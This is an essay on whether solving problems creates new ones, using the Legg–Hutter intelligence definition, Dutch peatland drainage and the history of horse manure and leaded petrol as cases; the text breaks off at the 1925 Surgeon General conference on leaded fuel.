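# Does solving problems create new ones? Side effects and the judgement of goal-directed intelligence

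## What is claimed, and how to test it against a case

An unintended consequence is an effect of an action that was not part of its purpose. Some are welcome, but the harmful ones have been studied most. Doctors prescribed thalidomide to relieve morning sickness, and the drug killed or deformed thousands of babies. Builders chose asbestos because it resists fire, but its fibres cause cancer. Sociologists, historians and economists have tried since the 1930s to explain why such things happen. Some writers have concluded that solving problems is itself a main source of new ones, so people who get better at reaching their goals may also do more damage on the way. People now have the same worry about machines that pursue goals. Whether the conclusion is right depends largely on how strongly it is stated and on what causes the harm.

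### The claim

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist, historian and lay theologian, gave the conclusion its most sweeping form. He wrote in 1954 that every technical application has unforeseeable secondary effects "more disastrous than the lack of the technique would have been" (quoted in Countercurrents, *Jacques Ellul a prophet for our tech saturated times*, 2018). In 1962 he sent an essay, "The Technological Order", to a conference on technology convened by the editors of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* in Santa Barbara, California. *Confronting the Technological Society* (Matlack, 2014) describes the essay's argument and the quarrel it started. Ellul accepted that people can still govern particular technologies, but argued that they had lost control of "technique", his word for the whole body of rational methods by which a society makes any activity more efficient. Machines are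 only the most visible part of it.

Peralta (2003), in *La noción de ambivalencia en Jacques Ellul*, sets out four propositions about technical progress from a 1965 article by Ellul, with their examples. The first is that every advance brings losses as well as gains. Nineteenth-century hygiene lengthened lives, but in Ellul's view it also left people in more fragile health and dependent on further techniques to stay alive. The second is that technical progress raises more problems than it solves. Mechanisation and the division of labour made production more efficient but, as Marx had argued, also created the proletariat, a different kind of problem from those engineers know how to treat. The third is that nobody can separate the harmful effects from the good ones. When a process becomes faster, smaller mistakes disrupt more of the system, and the controls that organisations then add make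 them bureaucratic. The fourth is that every advance has some effects that nobody can foresee, as when a new medicine harms certain patients despite all precautions.

These propositions are harder to reconcile than Ellul supposed. He conceded that gains and losses often fall in different fields, with no common measure between them. Without one, it is hard to see how anyone could show that the losses are greater. In the hygiene example, we would have to weigh the delicate health of certain people against the fact that they would otherwise have died as children.

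The audience in Santa Barbara had objections too. Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, suggested that Ellul's notion of technique was too broad. This is a serious objection, because if technique covers every efficient method in every field, almost any modern trouble counts as one of its effects, and no case can count against the thesis. Robert Watson-Watt, a pioneer of radar, replied mostly with a joke, attributing Ellul's pessimism to a diet of printed paper. Ellul's remedy was for people to agree not to do everything they can. Peralta answers that such restraint cannot suffice against a system that Ellul himself describes as governing itself and growing by itself.

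A recent version of the thesis keeps the pattern but drops the self-governing system. The Consilience Project, an online publication on risks to civilisation, argues in *Development in Progress* (2024) that most of the gravest problems people now face are "the unintended outcomes of humans attempting to solve other problems". Its examples are climate change, nuclear war and the extinction of species. On this account, people succeed in reaching their goals and do the damage along the way. The article argues that societies judge progress by a narrow set of metrics, mainly of economic and military growth, and that pursuing these metrics tends to harm whatever they omit. It concludes that a change should count as progress only if its makers identify the harms to others and deal with them in advance, as far as they reasonably can. The archaeologist Sander van der Leeuw has built a theory of long-run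 social change on a similar pattern, with the draining of the Dutch peatlands as one of its cases.

The Consilience Project supports its thesis with a long study of artificial fertiliser and several shorter examples. One is Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart disease and is estimated to have caused tens of thousands of deaths. Another is asbestos, which by the article's figure still causes about 255,000 excess deaths a year. Nuclear weapons fit the thesis less well. The article counts them as an unforeseen harm of solving the problem of the Second World War, but their lasting danger comes from the power their makers wanted, while the heart disease caused by Vioxx was a side effect.

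### How strong a claim?

This literature conflates three claims of very different strength: that solutions sometimes create problems, that they always do, and that the new problems outweigh the old.

One well-documented case, such as Vioxx, is enough to show that solutions sometimes create problems. Defenders of technology readily accept this. Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?*, an essay that ends by asking for more technical progress, lists inventions that went wrong, including asbestos and the pesticide DDT. If the claim is only that solutions sometimes create problems, the only interesting questions are how often this happens and why.

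The claim that solutions always create problems is far easier to refute, since a single harmless solution is enough, and its supporters do not always notice this. The best-known book on the subject is *Why Things Bite Back* (1996), by the American historian Edward Tenner. According to a review in Invention & Technology, Tenner holds that technical developments "nearly always" produce unforeseen harmful results, which allows for exceptions. The summary from the book's publisher, 4th Estate, makes the claim universal by promising such a result for "every great advance".

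Establishing such a law would require either a sample of solutions chosen without knowing how they turned out or a general argument that covers every case. No such sample exists. The Consilience Project insists that its disasters are not outliers and that people are naive about a technology's full effects more often than not, but it chose its examples because they went badly. It also mentions that chemists know of more than 279 million substances. To support the argument, we would need to know what share of those in use has done harm on the scale of DDT, and a list of notorious cases can't show that.

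Ellul's general argument was that methods in different fields depend on one another, so a change in one spreads to the rest. That gives good reason to expect every solution to have further effects, but not that those effects will be bad. The Bocconi University essay judges most unexpected effects of new technology to be probably negative, but denies that all of them are. The universal claim becomes trivially true if every cost counts as a problem, since even washing one's hands would then create a problem, because soap costs money. To test the claim seriously, one has to decide in advance how large a harm must be before it counts.

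Showing that the new problems outweigh the old requires putting benefits and harms into comparable units, comparing both with what would have happened without the solution, and choosing a date at which to stop counting. All three are difficult. The Bocconi essay points out that when an invention uses up something scarce that nobody owns, such as clean air, economists' usual calculations treat it as free and so overstate productivity growth. The end date matters because a harmful effect usually prompts a fix, which may have harmful effects of its own, and this may repeat several times. A solution will look worse if the count stops after the first harm than if it stops after the repair, and a further harm may make it look worse again.

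The Acton Institute's *Technological Bluff* explains that Ellul's later book of the same name attacks the assumption that the good effects of technology will always outweigh the bad. He was right that we can't assume this, but the good might still outweigh the bad usually, seldom or never, and we have to look at particular cases to find out which. Optimists need that evidence too. The Bocconi essay says that repairing or replacing harmful techniques has worked more often than not, but it gives no count either.

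Even the strongest of these claims would not settle what to do, because leaving a problem alone also has consequences. People who oppose reform for other reasons have long used arguments of this kind. The economist Albert Hirschman sorted them into three: the reform will make things worse, it will achieve nothing, or it will endanger what earlier reforms won. A critic of technological "solutionism" writing in Policy Options uses all three against fashionable fixes but still does not recommend inaction, because many of the problems those fixes are meant to solve are real and urgent.

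### Terms, and a definition of intelligence

A gardener who wants roses free of greenfly inspects the bushes every week and sprays wherever she finds insects. She is an optimising system, meaning something that repeatedly changes the world to raise its score on some objective. A firm, a market or a computer program can be one too. The objective, in her case clean roses, is the outcome the system acts to bring about, whether someone has written it down or we have to infer it from what earns the system a reward.

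The spray also kills ladybirds. This is a side effect, a change that comes from pursuing the objective but is not part of it. Some of the spray drifts over the fence and kills the neighbour's bees. That loss is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. Because ladybirds eat greenfly, the greenfly now come back faster, and she must spray more often just to keep the roses as they were. The garden is now in disequilibrium. She has pushed it away from the balance that kept it steady, and it needs continued effort or some further change to settle. She may well be fond of ladybirds and of her neighbour, in which case "clean roses" is a proxy objective, one that covers only some of the things she cares about.

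Is a gardener who gets cleaner roses a more intelligent one? On the definition most often cited in work on artificial intelligence, she is, other things being equal. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

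Here π is the agent and Υ(π) its intelligence. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate and in which total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent expects to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

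The sum counts only rewards, weighted by the simplicity of each environment. Suppose that one environment takes 3 digits to describe and another takes 5, so that their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that expects a reward of 0.8 in the simpler one and 0.4 in the other scores 0.1 + 0.0125 = 0.1125 across the two. If the simpler environment is the garden, and only clean roses are rewarded, the agent gets this score whether the bees live or die. A second agent that spares the bees and gets slightly worse roses might expect 0.7 in the garden and the same 0.4 in the other environment. It would score 0.1, so the measure would rank it as less intelligent than the first.

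If the reward included a large enough penalty for dead bees, the ranking would reverse, though the definition would stay the same. So a high score is evidence only of the ability to bring about whatever the reward specifies. Goal-directed intelligence, in this sense, is the ability to achieve objectives in many different environments, whether or not the objectives are good. People who blame intelligence for the harm and people who blame the objective can both start from this definition.

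### Why consequences escape the people who cause them

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", which Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* calls the first and most complete analysis of the concept. Merton named five sources of unanticipated consequences. The first is ignorance, a lack of the knowledge needed to predict the result. The second is error, which includes mistakes of reasoning and, often, repeating what worked before after circumstances have changed. The third, the "imperious immediacy of interest", is wanting the immediate result so much that one refuses to consider any other. The fourth is basic values, when people feel that they must act in a certain way whatever follows. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and thrift, which produced wealth and, with it, the decline of thrift. The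 fifth is the self-defeating prediction, a public forecast that fails because it changes how people behave.

Merton's word was "unanticipated", and later writers have often used "unintended" as if it meant the same, but people can anticipate a consequence without intending it. Econlib gives the example of John Locke, who argued in the seventeenth century against a bill to lower the legal maximum rate of interest, which its supporters hoped would help borrowers. Locke predicted that lenders and borrowers would find ways round the law, that borrowers would bear the cost of doing so, and that credit would become scarcer. If Parliament had passed the bill and Locke had been right, he would have foreseen harm that the bill's supporters never intended.

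Tenner added a distinction between revenge effects and ordinary side effects. In his example, hair loss from chemotherapy is a side effect, but a second cancer as deadly as the first is a revenge effect, because it brings back the danger the treatment was meant to remove. Reviewers tend to use the term for almost any unforeseen harm, but the narrower sense is more useful. In the gardener's case, the dead bees are a side effect and the faster return of the greenfly is a revenge effect. It is also a revenge effect when insects and bacteria evolve resistance to the poisons people use on them.

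Tenner also argued that technology is good at solving acute problems but tends to leave behind diffuse, chronic ones that no single effort will fix. The London Review of Books review of *Why Things Bite Back* illustrates the difference with airliners and potholes. An airliner either stays in the air or does not, so airlines maintain their aircraft well even in poor countries. A road with potholes is still usable, so a government can neglect it for years. If Tenner is right, benefits and harms also become harder to weigh against each other, because the benefit is sudden and visible while the harm is spread thinly over many people and years.

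### Four explanations and two questions

There are four possible explanations when a solution has done harm. The first is ignorance, meaning that the people in charge did not know the harm would follow, though this excuses them only if they could not have found out at the time. The second is a narrow objective, meaning that they set a goal that took no account of the harm. The third is divided control, meaning that the people who could have prevented the harm did not suffer from it. The fourth is an unavoidable trade-off, meaning that no available choice would have avoided the harm. On Merton's list, ignorance and error belong largely to the first explanation, and immediacy of interest and basic values largely to the second. His list has no counterpart to divided control.

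Two questions help tell the explanations apart in a given case: whether a better-informed optimiser with the same objective would have avoided the harm, and whether an equally able optimiser with the same knowledge but a wider objective would have avoided it.

The gardener's two side effects have different causes. The greenfly return because she didn't know that ladybirds eat them. Had she known, she would have sprayed less for the sake of the roses alone. The bees die because her objective leaves them out. She could learn exactly how spray drifts and still spray as before, because losing the bees doesn't harm her roses. In general, a better-informed optimiser would have its own reasons to avoid a revenge effect, provided that its objective covers a long enough period. If the gardener is selling the house in the autumn, next year's greenfly don't matter to her, and the fault is in her objective,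 as it is with the bees.

Two answers of "no" do not yet prove a trade-off. A drug company that cares only about morning sickness will not be stopped by learning that its pill harms the unborn child, and one that cares about the child but has no idea of the danger will not stop either. A company with both the knowledge and the concern would. The full set of possibilities therefore looks like this:

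| What would have prevented the harm | Explanation | In the garden |
|---|---|---|
| More knowledge, same objective | Ignorance | The greenfly return faster |
| A wider objective, same knowledge | Narrow objective | She knows about the bees and ignores them |
| Both together | Ignorance and a narrow objective | She neither knows nor cares about the bees |
| A wider objective, but only if others share it or can enforce it | Divided control | Every garden in the street uses the spray |
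| Nothing that was available | Unavoidable trade-off | Every remedy that saves the roses kills bees |

Both questions assume a single optimiser, so they are harder to apply when control is divided. If a hundred gardeners spray, one who stops for the sake of the bees may save none of them. The answer to the question about the wider objective is then "no" for her alone but "yes" for the whole street, so one has to specify whose objective one is widening. The Bocconi University essay explains that this widening seldom happens unprompted because the harm usually falls on a large population and the party causing it has no incentive to pay for a remedy, so regulators or courts have to compel one. A city or state can do this for local harm, but governments must first agree among themselves when the harm is planetary.

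"Better-informed" also needs care. The same essay observes that many inventions work before anyone understands why, so the missing knowledge may not exist anywhere. In other cases, it is already on file. The Consilience Project notes that manufacturers have often known of a product's harms long before the public did, that some hid or destroyed the evidence, and that the real difficulty of prediction later gave them a convenient excuse. Anyone who pleads ignorance should therefore show, with dates, what had been found out, who had heard of it, and what a reasonable search would have turned up. Anyone who claims a trade-off was unavoidable should list the alternatives open at the time and the disadvantages of each.

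## Draining the Dutch peatlands

People in the western Netherlands have been draining peat for about a thousand years, so the region offers one of the longest records for studying these questions. Van der Leeuw tells its history in a chapter of *Social Sustainability, Past and Future* called "Solutions Always Cause Problems". The title states the universal claim, which one region can't establish. But historians can date most of the steps, so we can ask what people wanted at each one and what they could have known.

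### From marsh to lake to farmland

Peat consists of dead plants that have not fully rotted because they lie in water. Around 2000 BCE, shifting currents in the North Sea built up a row of ridges along the Dutch coast. Fresh water collected behind them, and a peat marsh grew. The first settlers lived in groups of one to four houses on the higher tufts and along the creeks. They dug ditches around their houses and later raised the houses on small mounds. Around 900 CE, settlers began working together to enclose whole pieces of land with dikes.

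Large-scale drainage followed between about 1000 and 1300, when a growing population needed more grain. Local rulers granted stretches of wilderness to groups of settlers, who cut them into strips about 1,250 metres long and 114 metres wide, with ditches between. Drained peat is very fertile, and the first harvests were good. But the ground began to sink, and rainwater no longer ran off so easily. Around 1150, sand also closed the mouth of the Old Rhine west of Leiden, so river water backed up behind the dunes. By 1280 Rijnland, the district around Leiden, needed a dam, canals and locks on a scale no village could manage. The inhabitants created a water authority, the Hoogheemraadschap, which could overrule every other authority in its territory, but only on matters of water.

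In the fourteenth century many fields became too wet for grain, and farmers turned them into pasture. Cheap grain from the Baltic made this change easier. Farmers could still let water out through sluices at low tide until the land sank too far, which happened between the fourteenth and the early sixteenth century, depending on the place. After that they had to lift the water out. The first drainage mills in Rijnland date from 1408.

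Meanwhile the towns were short of firewood, and dried peat burns well. People had dug it for fuel since about 1100. As the price rose, more and more farmers with soggy land found that it was worth most as turf, and sold it as fuel. They dug down to the clay or sand and left lakes up to about six metres deep. Storms eroded the soft banks, so the lakes grew. The largest, the Haarlemmermeer, doubled in size between 1250 and 1848.

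Digging also undermined the water authority's finances. A land tax paid for the dikes, and the authority lost that income when digging turned land into lakes. It first made diggers buy other taxable land as compensation, and in the seventeenth century it began to tax the peat itself. The authority was responsible for keeping water out, but it now depended on income from digging that flooded the land. In 1675 the main dam broke twice, perhaps because the authority had put off repairs that it could not afford. The towns lent it the money to mend the dam, and it later borrowed more against future peat taxes.

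From the seventeenth century onwards, investors from the towns pumped many of the lakes dry. They dug a canal round each lake and built windmills in rows, each lifting the water a little higher until it reached the canal. The lake beds made good farmland. The Haarlemmermeer was too big and too expensive to drain this way. After two storms in 1836 drove its water to the gates of Amsterdam and into the streets of Leiden, the state paid for three steam pumping stations, which emptied the lake between 1848 and 1852. It had covered 180 square kilometres to an average depth of four metres, and Amsterdam's airport now stands on its bed.

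Erkens, van der Meulen and Middelkoop (2016), in *Double trouble*, calculated how much peat had been lost since the year 1000 by subtracting a map of today's surface from a reconstruction of the surface at that time. They found a loss of 19.8 cubic kilometres, which lowered the coastal plain by 1.9 metres on average and brought most of it below sea level. Drainage caused at least 66% of the loss, and digging caused 34%. The total depends on the height of the old bogs, which the researchers assumed was two metres above sea level, with a possible range of one to four.

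### Why drained peat sinks

Above the water table, air gets into the peat. Microbes use the oxygen to break down the plant remains, and the carbon escapes as carbon dioxide (oxidation). As the peat dries, its fibres and pores also shrink, mostly permanently. Below the water table, the peat carries more weight than before, because water no longer partly supports the layers above it. The extra load squeezes water out of the peat (consolidation) and keeps slowly deforming it for years afterwards (creep).

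*The relationship between ditch water level and peat subsidence* (Hessel, Bakema et al., 2025) separated these effects using metal plates anchored at several depths at 29 sites, some of them for 50 years. About two-thirds of the sinking took place in the top 80 centimetres, where oxygen can penetrate, and one-third in the wet peat below.

Some of the movement is temporary, because peat swells when wet and shrinks when dry. *Unravelling shallow subsurface deformation processes leading to land subsidence* (van Asselen and Erkens, 2026) finds that the mix of lasting and temporary movement differs greatly from site to site. According to *Reducing greenhouse gas emissions in peatlands*, an article from the Dutch research institute Deltares, the surface can rise or fall by six or even ten centimetres in a year, so it takes about a decade of measurements to see the trend.

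The ground keeps sinking because farmers need the water to be a certain distance below the grass. When the ground sinks, the field gets wet again, so they lower the ditch water, more peat dries out, and the ground sinks further. They may gain little by this. *50 jaar maaivelddaling van veengrasland* (Bakema, Hessel and colleagues, 2025), a report on fifty years of sinking peat grassland, draws on the work of the soil researcher C.J. Schothorst to recount the history of the Zegvelderbroek polder, a piece of low land with its own controlled water level. Between 1877 and 1965 its managers lowered the water by half a metre, but the ground sank by the same amount, so the fields ended up no drier. In a trial there that began in 1952, researchers lowered the ditch water by 40 centimetres. Over 20 years the ground sank by 23.5 centimetres, nearly half of that in the first two years. Some of this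 sinking would have happened anyway, but it cancelled more than half of the extra drainage depth.

Better pumps made the ground sink faster:

| Period and place | Means of drainage | Sinking per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before steam pumps, peatlands in general | Ditches and sluices, then windmills | 1.3–2.0 mm |
| 1877–1965, Zegvelderbroek | Steam pumps and their successors | 6 mm |
| 1970s, measuring sites | Deeper ditches | about 9 mm |
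| 2010–2020, measuring sites | Ditches mostly about as deep | about 5 mm |

For comparison, Hijma (2025) estimates in *Bodemdalingsmonitor 2025 Geologische bodemdaling in het kustfundament* that natural geological sinking at the six main Dutch tide stations is 3.9 centimetres a century, or about 0.4 millimetres a year.

### Exchanging frequent risks for rare ones

Van der Leeuw (2019) offers a general explanation for histories like this one in *Defining the Challenge*, an earlier chapter of the same book. People can keep track of only a few of the things that vary in a natural process and affect its result. They act on a simplified picture, but their actions change many things that the picture leaves out. A farmer with a wet field thinks about the water level and assumes that the ground level is fixed, but in peat the ground level depends on the water level.

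Van der Leeuw concludes that when people act against the dangers they meet often, they create others that are slower, rarer and unknown to them. These accumulate, and a crisis comes when so many occur at once that the society cannot deal with them all. Experience helps less than one might hope, because each intervention changes the environment by more than people learn about it, and because earlier events determine which remedies they can choose from. In Rijnland, for example, mounds protected houses from seasonal floods. Dikes then protected whole fields, but left their owners exposed to floods that come once in decades or centuries.

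Part of this shift would occur even if dikes created no new danger, because people build them to stop all but the largest floods, which are rare. The theory is more interesting if the remaining floods also become worse, as they did in the peatlands. Once the ground lay below the water outside, a flood could no longer drain away by itself, and far more people and houses were in its path.

The new risks were most plausibly *unknown* to the medieval settlers. At Zegvelderbroek the ground sank by an average of 1.7 millimetres a year over the nine centuries before steam, or 8.5 centimetres in fifty years. A peat field may move that much between seasons, so nobody could have noticed the sinking without a fixed mark to measure from. However, van der Leeuw gives a much higher rate for the intensively farmed peat of Rijnland, about a metre a century, which a farmer would have seen within his own lifetime.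 That rate can't have held throughout, or the land would have dropped by nearly nine metres before the steam pumps arrived. It may have held for a time, since newly drained peat sinks fastest at the start. Ignorance probably excuses the first generations, but it is a weaker excuse for farmers in the fourteenth century, who were giving up grain because their fields had become too wet, although they may have thought that the water was rising.

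The first settlers would probably have dug the ditches even if they had known the harm that drainage would cause. They wanted grain within a year or two, and most of the harm would fall on their great-grandchildren.

The peat diggers can't claim they didn't know about the damage. Anyone could see the hole, and the water authority was trying to restrict digging because of it. But the digger kept the money from selling the turf, while the waves hit his neighbours' land. The authority that might have stopped him came to depend on the tax revenue. This is a case of divided control, made worse because the authority responsible for preventing the damage had a financial interest in it.

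The most recent choice is the best documented. In the 1960s, dairy farms on the peat were heading for financial trouble. Farmers elsewhere were coping with rising wages by buying machines and keeping more cattle, but wet peat was too soft to carry either for much of the year. The remedy was to lower the ditch water across the peatlands. Bakema and colleagues record that faster sinking was among the most feared consequences, citing a 1967 paper by Schothorst. Researchers were worried enough to start measuring the damage as it happened, and many of the plates in the ground date from that time.

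Knowing more about the sinking would therefore have changed little. The alternatives were to leave the water high and let many farms fail, or to pay farmers to go on working wet land. Both were unattractive but possible, so it is hard to call the harm an unavoidable trade-off. Van der Leeuw is right that the Dutch exchanged frequent dangers for rarer ones, but his claim that they did not know what they were taking on fits the early period much better than the later one.

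### Why it is hard to stop

Lock-in occurs when earlier choices have made every alternative more expensive than carrying on. Rijnland was locked in by the eighteenth century. Farming paid badly, income from peat was falling, and protecting the lake shores cost more and more, so people asked whether the area was worth keeping. Abandoning it would have caused major floods, so they decided to drain more lakes instead.

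The ground is still sinking. Bakema and colleagues put the average at 7 millimetres a year between 1970 and 2020, with some sites at about 2 millimetres and others above 17. They attribute the slowdown since the 1970s mainly to a change in the top half-metre of peat, which has turned into a more earthy soil. Higher water was not the main cause, since most ditches stayed about as deep. Several of the fastest-sinking sites also dropped out of the measurements before 2010, which may explain part of the slowdown.

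A house on piles stays in place while the ground around it sinks, and the pipes running into it break. The sinking soil can also drag on the piles. Wooden piles rot if the groundwater drops below their tops. By a recent estimate, about 425,000 residential buildings in the Netherlands have a raised risk of foundation damage, including many on clay, where drought is often the cause. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *De Staat van Ons Water 2025*, the Dutch government's annual report on water, attributes extensive damage to buildings and infrastructure in the west and north to sinking ground. It also restates the principle that homeowners are primarily responsible for their foundations. A homeowner may therefore have to pay for damage caused by a water level that suits the farm next door.

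Decaying peat affects people much further away because it produces about 2–3% of Dutch carbon dioxide emissions. The government has agreed to cut emissions from the peatlands by at least a million tonnes a year by 2030. Its draft national plan of 2025 aims for groundwater 20 to 40 centimetres below the surface.

How much would that help? Hessel and colleagues fitted a straight line to their 29 sites:

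S = 1.30 L − 0.08

Here S is the sinking in centimetres a year and L is the depth of the ditch water below the surface in metres. The formula gives 0.70 centimetres a year with the water at 60 centimetres and 0.31 with the water at 30, so raising the water from 60 to 30 centimetres below the surface would cut the sinking by more than half. But the formula explains only 56% of the variation between sites, and it seems to underestimate the sinking where the water is already high. At one site in Zegveld with the water just 18 centimetres down, it predicts about 0.15 centimetres a year, but the researchers measured 0.47.

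A likely reason is that groundwater in the middle of a field drops far below the ditches in summer. Bakema and colleagues conclude that stopping the process completely seems impossible. They also question raising groundwater to within 20 centimetres of the surface, since very wet peat gives off much more methane, another greenhouse gas.

For farmers, high water means a partial return to the conditions they escaped in the 1960s. Until the 1950s they could reach much of this land only on foot or by boat, and at haymaking they dammed the furrows in the lowest parts to keep ditch water off the grass. *Measures to reduce land subsidence and greenhouse gas emissions in peatlands* (Wils, van den Akker and colleagues, 2025) describes two options: tighter control of groundwater on existing farms, and new kinds of farming that can work on very wet or flooded land. Both need water, which may be hard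 to find. In May and June 2025 the rainfall deficit reached levels typical of the driest 5% of years, and water managers were banning withdrawals from ditches and wells. The government also wants to limit how much water the peatlands bring in from elsewhere.

### What the drainage achieved

But drainage also provided food, fuel and places to live for a thousand years. Drained peat fed the early population. Turf heated the houses and fuelled the industries of Leiden, Haarlem and Amsterdam. Farmers whose land had become too wet moved to the towns or went to sea, often in misery, and their cheap labour helped to build Dutch trade. Without drainage, peat growth might have kept the plain above the sea, as it had until about 1000, but few people could have lived there. To judge drainage, we have to compare today's low, crowded and productive country with a higher, almost empty marsh.

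Part of the money for draining the Haarlemmermeer also came from plantations in the Dutch East Indies, whose workers had no say in the project and got no farmland from it.

The Dutch have also become much safer from floods. The last great disaster, in 1953, killed more than 1,800 people in the south-west, where dikes had not been properly maintained during the war. In response, the government built the Delta Works, a system of dams and barriers, and no comparable flood has happened since. According to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, dunes, dams and dikes now protect about 60% of the country, which is among the best-protected deltas in the world. Seventy years without a comparable flood are good evidence against frequent floods, but little evidence about the risk of a flood that comes once in a thousand years. The condition of the dikes is a better guide to that risk. The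 ministry expects that about 1,400 kilometres of the main defences will need strengthening by 2050, because of rising seas and changing rivers as well as sinking land.

On balance, it is hard to argue that the medieval settlers should have left the marsh alone. The deeper drainage of the 1960s is harder to defend. It kept dairy farms in business, but the country was no longer short of food or land the way it had been in 1200, and the people who ordered the drainage knew the ground would sink.

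### Keeping the land dry

Van der Leeuw proposes that we treat change as normal and ask what keeps things stable. The undrained marsh needed no upkeep, because the peat grew as the sea rose. Dry fields below sea level are in disequilibrium and last only as long as people pay for pumping and repairs. The broken dam of 1675 and the neglected dikes of 1953 show what can happen when upkeep falls behind. Yet the Dutch have maintained such fields for centuries, so a disequilibrium can last a very long time if the people who depend on it can afford to maintain it.

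The amount of upkeep depends on the soil. On the clay bed of a drained lake, the work of pumping out rain and seepage stays roughly the same from year to year, because clay is mostly mineral and does not rot. The Haarlemmermeer has had no major reversal since 1852, although reclaimed lakes are the lowest land in the country. On peat, pumping lowers the ground, so more pumping is needed later. Water managers can slow the sinking, but so far they have found no way to stop it while the land is farmed.

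## The petrol engine: horse manure, lead, smog and carbon dioxide

The Dutch paid to maintain one solution for centuries. In city transport, people have more often replaced one harmful solution with another. Cars replaced horses, which had fouled the streets. Engineers added lead to petrol to make engines run better and later removed it, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters meant to prevent smog. Those converters do not reduce carbon dioxide emissions, and electric motors are now replacing petrol engines.

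### City horses

*Urban Pollution*, a 1970s article in American Heritage, estimates that American cities held between 3 and 3.5 million horses in 1900. A working horse dropped about 22 pounds of manure a day. New York and Brooklyn had at least 150,000 horses in 1880, which would have produced roughly 1,500 tonnes a day. New York had profited from manure in 1803, when it spent about $26,000 on street cleaning and sold what it collected for more than $29,000. By the end of the century there was far more manure than farmers wanted. *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (Morris, 2007) describes stable owners paying to have it carted away, and vacant lots with heaps 40 or even 60 feet high.

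In New York in 1900, horses and the vehicles they pulled killed 200 people, about 6 per 100,000 residents. Morris compares this with the 344 people who died in car accidents there in 2003 and concludes that the death rate was about 75% higher in 1900. On census figures for the whole city, the difference is nearer 40%. The comparison also leaves out the decades when cars were most dangerous. In 1937, road accidents killed about 30 per 100,000 Americans.

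The number of deaths from disease is much less certain. Houseflies breed in manure and can carry typhoid and infant diarrhoea. In 1908 Harold Bolce, a magazine writer arguing for cars, blamed manure dust for 20,000 deaths a year in New York. That would have been more than a quarter of all deaths in the city.

Many accounts, including Morris's, add that in 1894 *The Times* of London predicted that manure would bury the city's streets nine feet deep within about fifty years, and that an 1898 international planning conference in New York broke up early because the delegates could see no solution. The prediction seems to be an invention. *The Impossible Battle against Fake News* (Bardi, 2018) cites a *Times* article in which Rose Wild reported that the paper had never printed it. *Crisis of 1894* (2020), a page on the personal website The Attic of Gallimaufry, traces the story to a 2004 article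 by the historian Stephen Davies, who named neither the writer nor the issue of the paper. A planning conference probably did take place, but nobody has produced minutes showing that it ended in despair. The story is poor evidence for its usual moral, that forecasts of disaster come to nothing, because by 1900 many people already expected engines to replace horses.

Street sweepers, electric trams and cars all helped solve the problem. In the 1890s George Waring reorganised New York's street sweepers, to great effect, and electric trams replaced the horses that had pulled streetcars. Cars and lorries then took over most of the horses' remaining work. The number of horses in New York fell from 128,000 in 1910 to 56,000 in 1920, according to the NYC Municipal Archives. *Scientific American* had expected the change to improve public health "to an almost incalculable degree", and the streets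 did become cleaner, with far fewer flies.

Morris thinks a horse did more environmental damage per mile than a modern car, but says cars may do more in total because people travel so much further. Whether the new problem outweighs the old therefore depends partly on whether the extra travel counts as a benefit.

### Engine knock, and why lead stops it

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air in a cylinder and lights it with a spark. A flame spreads through the mixture, and the hot gas pushes a piston. The more the engine compresses the mixture first, the more work it gets from the same fuel. In an idealised engine, the share of the heat that becomes work is

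η = 1 − r^(1−γ)

Here r is the compression ratio, the largest volume of the cylinder divided by the smallest, and γ is a property of the gas, about 1.4 for air. With a ratio of 4, typical of cars around 1920, the formula gives an efficiency of 43%. With a ratio of 8 it gives 56%, or about a third more work from each litre of fuel. Real engines are much less efficient, but they also gain from higher compression.

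Knock limits how much designers can compress the mixture of fuel and air. As the flame spreads, it squeezes and heats the unburnt mixture. If that mixture gets hot enough, it explodes before the flame arrives. The shock makes a knocking noise, wastes power and can damage the piston.

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors who later helped to develop the first CFC refrigerants, found that tetraethyl lead stopped the knock. Less than one part in a thousand in the fuel was enough. The tetraethyl lead molecule, a lead atom joined to four small hydrocarbon groups, breaks apart in the hot cylinder, and the lead forms fine particles of lead oxide. Before fuel explodes, it goes through a chain of reactions in which radicals, highly reactive fragments of molecules, produce more radicals. The lead oxide removes some of these radicals, which delays the explosion long enough for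 the flame to arrive.

Lead oxide would have built up in the engine and fouled the valves and spark plugs, so manufacturers added compounds of bromine and chlorine. These turned the lead into substances that left the engine with the exhaust and spread through the streets.

Ethanol also prevents knock. Midgley knew this, and in 1921 he drove a car to an engineers' meeting on petrol mixed with 30% alcohol. But General Motors could patent the use of tetraethyl lead, while anyone could distil alcohol. Alcohol also had disadvantages. It had to make up a tenth or more of the fuel, it cost more than petrol, and distillers would have needed a lot of grain.

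Some of the land needed to grow that grain was becoming available. Morris estimates that city horses at their peak ate the produce of about 15 million acres. At 1920s maize yields, that area could have supplied roughly a billion gallons of alcohol a year, about a tenth of the volume of petrol Americans burned in 1925. That would have been enough for a weak blend in every tank, but not for Midgley's 30% blend.

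### What people knew about lead

People have known since Roman times that lead is poisonous (World Economic Forum, *Leaded petrol officially eliminated in 'milestone' for global health*, 2021), but in the 1920s they did not know what breathing small amounts for years would do. In October 1922 a scientist at the US Public Health Service warned that lead from exhausts could endanger people on busy roads. When the Surgeon General, who headed the service, raised the matter, Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that nobody had tested this. Within weeks he was taking time off to recover from lead poisoning.

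Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923 under the brand name "Ethyl", which left out the word "lead". The first people it killed were workers who made the additive. In October 1924, poisoning at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey killed five men and put dozens in hospital. Staff there called one building the "looney gas building" because the poison caused delusions and convulsions. Workers also died at plants run by other firms. New York and several other places banned the fuel. In May 1925 the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil owned, suspended sales while the Surgeon General held a conference.

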